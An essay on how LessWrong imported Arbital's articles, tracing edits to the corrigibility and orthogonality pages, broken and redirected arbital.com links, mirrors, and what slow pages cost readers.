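LessWrong had its own text on corrigibility before the import. According to the edit history in AI Alignment Forum's *Corrigibility*, that text was in a lens called "LW Wiki", which RobertM marked as deleted on 19 February 2025, the day before the announcement. The user Dakara had added 184 characters to it seven weeks earlier. The team seems to have done the opposite on the philosophy page. AI Alignment Forum's *Philosophy* records that RobertM renamed a lens "Arbital" and deleted it, also on 19 February. The team apparently decided page by page whether to show readers Arbital's text or LessWrong's, and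 this selection is much less visible than the reading list.

The corrigibility article has changed very little since. Tassilo Neubauer made three edits on 20 February 2025 that together added three characters and removed one. Bagiński made two on 23 March, the larger of which added 119 characters. Nobody had edited it again a year later. It still contained the instruction "explain utility indifference", which one of its authors must have left as a reminder, and several notes that a section belonged in a different article. The team had invited people to complete these unfinished parts.

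The AI Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis* has 33 revisions, four of which date from between the end of 2017 and the import. The article has had only one edit since the announcement.

| Date | Editor | Characters added | Characters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2018 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 417 | 77 |
| 5 December 2018 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 61 | 13 |
| 8 June 2022 | Rob Bensinger | None shown | None shown |
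| 19 November 2023 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 28 | 17 |
| 20 February 2025 | Morpheus | 23 | 22 |

A short edit in November 2023 changed the main claim. In the strong form of the thesis, Yudkowsky had written that there is no extra difficulty "in creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal", beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. He changed this to "in the existence of an intelligent agent that pursues a goal". The old wording could be read as a claim about how hard such a machine is to build, while the new wording is about which machines are possible. Critics of the old version would seem careless to a reader who checked only the new one.

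The imported article therefore contained wording from after 2017 even before anyone at LessWrong edited it. The newer wording also appears in the copy of Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* in GreaterWrong's older viewer, so Yudkowsky probably made the change on arbital.com. If so, at least one person could still log in there in late 2023, which narrows down when the logins failed. The viewer must also have received newer text since it opened in 2019, so it cannot be based on emmab's files alone.

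A reader can recover an earlier text from the page's history, which lists each revision's number, date and editor and shows the words added and removed. Revision 1.27.0, from 4 July 2017, is the orthogonality article as it stood at the end of that year. Readers can check it independently against the volunteer copies of June 2019, although those would already include the two edits from 2018.

### Signs of use in 2025 and 2026

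LessWrong's users liked the import. By April 2025 the announcement had 279 points and the reading list 207, according to LessWrong's page of posts by RobertM, where the next highest score was 121. GreaterWrong's archive shows scores of 281 and 207 in August, so nearly all the voting took place in the first two months. The votes were for the two posts, and a user could approve of the import without reading any of the articles.

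A member of the team also curated the reading list, meaning that LessWrong promoted it and emailed it to subscribers. The curator reported understanding even familiar ideas such as corrigibility more clearly, and said the concept of epistemic and instrumental efficiency was new to them. This is useful testimony from someone who read the pages, but the curation is not an independent judgement, because LessWrong made the list itself.

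The only later posts that link to the announcement are the reading list, a monthly roundup from March 2025, and an introduction to LessWrong's new feed from that May. A comment from July also links to it. Writers who find an article helpful would normally link to the article itself, so the number of links to the announcement is weak evidence of how often people read the articles.

By March 2026, at least a dozen LessWrong posts written since the import had the corrigibility tag, which links to the imported article. One of them, Zack M. Davis's "Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution", had 123 points. LessWrong's writers are clearly interested in the subject, but it is less clear that they read the article, since the site's guidance on tags warns that many people apply a tag without reading its description.

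## What slow pages and broken links cost readers

When LessWrong imported Arbital's articles, other websites still linked to arbital.com. A reader who clicks one of these links gets the article only if the old site loads it or a redirect leads to the new copy. Otherwise, the reader has to know that a copy exists and find it.

### One link and its later addresses

Yudkowsky created Arbital's main page on AI alignment on 26 March 2015. Its address was arbital.com/p/ai_alignment, where "ai_alignment" is the page's alias. At least three other sites now host the same page, each at a different address.

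In 2019 emmab linked to the static mirror at www.obormot.net/arbital, but its pages are now at arbital.obormot.net. The mirror shows the original Arbital address above its copy of the page, so anyone who searches the web for that address may find the text there.

GreaterWrong's viewer hosts Arbital's AI alignment page at arbital.greaterwrong.com/p/ai_alignment. Only the domain differs from the original address, so a reader who knows about the viewer can repair the link in a few seconds. LessWrong's wiki also replaces "/p/" with "/w/" and the underscore with a hyphen, so its address ends in "/w/ai-alignment".

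A reader who has only the old address cannot tell from it that there are copies on LessWrong and GreaterWrong, and an error from a failing server is unlikely to name either site. Most people would probably search for the title instead. That works well for "Nearest unblocked strategy", a phrase few people use outside discussions of Yudkowsky's article, but badly for "AI alignment", which appears on thousands of other pages.

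### Short IDs and lenses

Links that contain an ID are harder to repair because the reader may not know what the page was about. For example, arbital.com/p/1m1 was the address of a reader's comment, which Arbital gave its own ID as if it were an article. *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* (Geraschenko, 2016) argues that people defend a true but useless form of the orthogonality thesis, then rely on a useful but implausible one. On LessWrong the comment is part of the discussion of the orthogonality article, so a good redirect would have to open that discussion at the right comment.

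One reply to Geraschenko recommends a further argument whose address is arbital.com/p/5c followed by a 19-digit lens number. LessWrong imported the reply without changing the address, so some links that depend on arbital.com are on LessWrong itself.

| Part of the old address after the site's name | What it opened | What a reader can tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| /p/ai_alignment | An article | The subject |
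| /p/solomonoff_induction/?l=1hh | A lens on an article | The subject, but not which lens |
| /p/1m1 | A reader's comment | Nothing |
| /p/5c?lens= and a 19-digit number | A lens on an article | Nothing |

A link to a lens can also fail without the reader noticing. If a redirect ignored the code 1hh, the reader would get the short article on Solomonoff induction instead of the long dialogue. The page would load normally, and a reader who had never seen the dialogue would have no reason to look for it.

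The mirror has a similar problem inside its own pages. Its copy of the AI alignment page advises newcomers to learn about "priors and belief revision" and coherence arguments for expected utility, but it prints the codes 1zq and 7hh beside these phrases instead of links. The first is the code for the guide to Bayes' rule. GreaterWrong and LessWrong show the same advice without the codes.

GreaterWrong's viewer is the best place to try an old Arbital code. It opens the guide to Bayes' rule at its original lens code and the list of alignment pages at its original ID, 2v. LessWrong recreated that list under a new title, *The Tree of AI Alignment on Arbital*, which readers can't work out from the old ID.

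### The promised redirect

A redirect would spare readers this work. When a browser requested an old address, the arbital.com server would send back the new one, and the browser would open it, usually too quickly for the reader to notice. To set this up, somebody needs control of the arbital.com domain and a list that matches every old alias, ID and lens code to a page on LessWrong.

In *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the LessWrong team promised to redirect arbital.com links once Yudkowsky approved, and hoped to finish "within a few weeks". According to a footnote, his approval might require substantial changes to LessWrong's features and interface, so he was apparently going to judge whether LessWrong's version was good enough to replace the original.

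It is unclear whether the redirect ever started. The announcement still described it as a future plan in July 2026, but the team may not have updated the post. The last date it was definitely not in place is 20 February 2025, the day of the announcement.

Some evidence suggests the team prepared for it. In December 2025 the Alignment Forum, which uses LessWrong's software, showed Arbital's *Bayes' rule* at an address containing Arbital's old alias, with its underscore, and the old lens code. The guide also has a newer address based on its title, where the Alignment Forum shows Arbital's text in the same form. A site handling only its own addresses would not need to support Arbital's lens codes, so somebody probably built this to let arbital.com redirect old addresses with little change.

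This does not prove that arbital.com passes them on. It also concerns only an alias with a lens code, so it is weaker evidence about addresses that contain just an ID and no evidence about links to comments. If the redirect works, links to well-known articles probably work best, since the team would have tested those first.

In early 2026, the Arbital link on the AI alignment page of Longterm Wiki, a reference site, went to GreaterWrong's viewer, although LessWrong had hosted the article for about a year. Whoever chose the link may have found that arbital.com did not work, or may have copied the address from an older list. The link will need updating if the viewer closes.

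### LessWrong's own move in 2018

LessWrong had handled its own links more carefully. In 2018 its team had finished a new version of the forum at a temporary address and wanted to move it to lesswrong.com, which still hosted the old one. *Leaving beta* announced a vote on the move among users with at least 1,000 karma and promised that old links to the site would keep working if the move went ahead.

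A team member later explained that they had tried hard to keep this promise and watched the old site's visitor statistics to find any addresses they had missed. This method is sensible because it starts with the links people use. A list of pages in the database would not show, for example, that a popular blog had linked to an unusual form of an address.

Readers also discussed what to do if the redirects failed. One suggested keeping a static copy of the old forum at a separate address and sending old links there, with the Internet Archive as a second choice. Another doubted the Archive had everything, because its crawler might have missed comments that appeared only when a reader pressed a button. The team said it would keep several copies of the old database, and thought it would not be too difficult to produce a version without private messages and email addresses. Patrick Stevens got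 a less encouraging answer when he asked for Arbital's data at about the same time.

A working link could still lead to a page with missing content. One user noticed that the new LessWrong had lost both the questions and the results of old polls. A redirect from Arbital could also lead to an incomplete page, since some claims and votes may not have reached LessWrong.

The two moves differed in difficulty. In 2018 the LessWrong team controlled the old site's domain, kept the same name, and had to move the links before it could replace the old forum. With Arbital, the team could publish the articles on LessWrong without changing arbital.com, so it could announce that the import was finished before setting up the redirect. The delay affected only people arriving from elsewhere, who were less likely than LessWrong's own users to complain.

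### What readers lose when a link fails

A reader who sees an error at least knows that something has gone wrong. The person who reported the missing Solomonoff dialogue in 2019 knew what to look for and was talking to the person who had copied the site. Someone who followed the same link from a blog would probably have given up.

Slow pages can have the same effect even when they do load. In the replies to *The Lessons of Xanadu*, a LessWrong post from 2022, one reader wrote, "I dread when I have to look something up in Arbital." The reader thought the slowness could be fixed but also found the site confusing to navigate. Another said that Arbital was "functional and fine", that its only failure was not attracting users, and that it still had a couple of articles worth sending people to. Both may have been right, because someone searching for an answer has to wait for more pages to load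 than someone following a link to one article.

Yudkowsky's habit of splitting a subject into short linked articles made slow pages a bigger problem. At 30 seconds a page, a reader who opened ten of them would have waited five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for a single long essay on the same subject.

Xanadu, the subject of that post, was a system of linked documents that Ted Nelson and others had been developing for decades before the web existed. Its links were supposed to run in both directions so that they could not break. According to one of the replies, Arbital's team called its project "zanadu" before it had a name, as a reminder of how ambitious projects fail. But Arbital was an ordinary website, so its editors could not see or repair links to it from other sites.

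Readers could also search for articles, but Arbital's own search eventually broke, and general search engines may have found only empty page frames, as web archives probably did. The copies have created a new problem, because search engines often show only one of several nearly identical pages. A reader may land on the mirror, which has raw markup and missing links, and not learn that LessWrong has a better version.

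### Citations that lead to Arbital

Several websites came to depend on Arbital's guide to Bayes' rule. For example, Yudkowsky's older essay, *Bayes' Theorem*, opens with a notice that the Arbital guide has replaced it and that people should read the guide instead. The notice also says that some of the essay's interactive demonstrations no longer work, and offers an archived version. Readers who switched to the guide were using a website that was itself beginning to fail.

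The link still worked in May 2018. *Back to Basics* (2018) describes how a blogger, whose friend had asked for an introduction to Bayesian statistics, went to Yudkowsky's old essay, saw the notice, and followed the link. The guide asked what the blogger already knew and adapted the explanation. This feature was one of Arbital's most complicated, and it still worked five months after Andreev stopped work on the site. The blogger praised it, as well as the diagrams and the treatment of p-values, a common measure in statistical tests.

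Effective Altruism Concepts' *Bayes' rule*, a short reference article, also lists the guide as further reading, citing it to Arbital, 2016, and describing it as a tailored, visual explanation. That description was accurate when it was written, but readers who find the guide on the static mirror will get a fixed text that cannot adapt to them, even if its wording has not changed.

The citation would also be hard to check. Arbital's authors could edit a page many times in a year, so "2016" does not identify a version. A reader would have to find the guide on LessWrong, open its history and guess which revision was cited. This matters little for a formula unchanged since the eighteenth century, but more for an article such as the one on the orthogonality thesis, whose main claim Yudkowsky later reworded.

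### Content drift on the AI alignment page

The dates on the AI alignment page don't explain how it has changed. The mirror lists the last update as 27 January 2017. GreaterWrong's view of the LessWrong wiki lists the last edit to Arbital's page as 17 February 2025, by jimrandomh, who co-announced the import three days later. Someone checking a citation from 2017 might reasonably suspect that the text had been rewritten.

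The main text is the same, word for word, in all the copies, but they differ in how they show the long outline of the field that follows it. The mirror prints the outline as a block that begins with the command "%%%comment:". Judging by its name, this command kept the outline out of the published article, so that only editors saw it. GreaterWrong's viewer and LessWrong show the outline as ordinary text, with headings such as "Open problems" and "Partially solved problems".

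Somebody may have removed the command after 2019, or the software on both sites may have ignored it. If the software ignored it, readers now see a plan that Yudkowsky had chosen not to publish, and they cannot tell this from the page. The outline states, for instance, that researchers had partially solved interruptibility, the problem of how to stop a learning system without teaching it to avoid being stopped. A historian could easily quote this as Arbital's published view when it may have been only a note for a future draft.

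The change also has advantages. The outline is a useful record of how Yudkowsky divided the subject, and most readers of arbital.com would never have seen it. But the outline should have a label, because without one the page looks like a faithful copy with a recent date.

### How common broken links are

Links often fail, so Arbital's troubles are not unusual. For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), the Pew Research Center randomly sampled almost a million web pages that Common Crawl had archived between 2013 and 2023, and checked in October 2023 whether they still existed. A quarter were gone, including 38% of the pages from 2013. In most cases the rest of the website still worked. Pew also found that 54% of the 50,000 English Wikipedia articles it examined had at least one broken link in their references.

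Academic papers had the same problem earlier. *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) examined 3.5 million scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012 for reference rot, its term for link rot and content drift combined. Reference rot affected one article in five, and seven in ten of those that cited ordinary web pages. A follow-up, *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016), compared cited pages with archived copies from around the time of the citation and found that more than three quarters had changed.

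Pew counted a page as lost only when the page or its server no longer existed. By that standard Arbital did quite well, since its server was still answering at least some requests in February 2025, when the articles were eight to ten years old. But Pew's test, like Gwern's link checker, could miss slow pages and empty frames, so figures for dead links understate what Arbital's readers lost.

The studies also count all links equally, even though a few links can bring most of a site's readers. According to Andreev's *Arbital postmortem*, most of Arbital's daily visitors in 2016 came from Yudkowsky's old essay on Bayes' theorem. If that link had failed, Arbital would have lost most of its daily visitors, but a survey of broken links would have counted only one failure.

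### Whether decay kept the articles unread

Arbital's audience was already tiny in 2016, when the site had a full team, and most of those readers came for Bayes' theorem. The LessWrong team's guess in *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, that the platform never became popular, fits these figures better than blaming the site's decay after 2017 for how few people read Yudkowsky's alignment articles.

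The GreaterWrong viewer is further evidence that the site's decay was not the only thing that kept readers away. From June 2019, anyone could use the viewer to read the articles without the long waits. If slow pages had been the main obstacle, this should have removed it. Yet in 2025 the LessWrong team still thought most of the articles had too few readers. This evidence is limited, though, because people had to know about the viewer to use it, and visitors to arbital.com were unlikely to learn about it there.

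The size of Arbital's audience in 2016 also does not show how many people would have read a working site later. The site was already slow then, so even its early figures reflect its speed as well as interest in the articles. Far more people became interested in AI alignment after 2022, when chatbots brought the subject to public attention, and by then the site was in poor condition. Some of these people must have followed links to Arbital and left before the page appeared, and they would be missing from any comparison with 2016.

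People also recommended the articles. In May 2016 a contributor to LessWrong's old wiki found its page on the orthogonality thesis too thin to understand and proposed sending readers to Arbital instead of repairing the page. Six years later, one of the readers discussing Xanadu was still sending people to Arbital. A reference work that isn't famous gains readers through recommendations like these, which are useful only if the links work.

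So slow pages and broken links probably did not make the articles obscure, but they made it harder for the articles to become better known. Visitor figures for arbital.com from 2018 to 2025 would show how large this effect was, especially if they included how many people left before an article loaded. Neither MIRI nor LessWrong appears to have published any.
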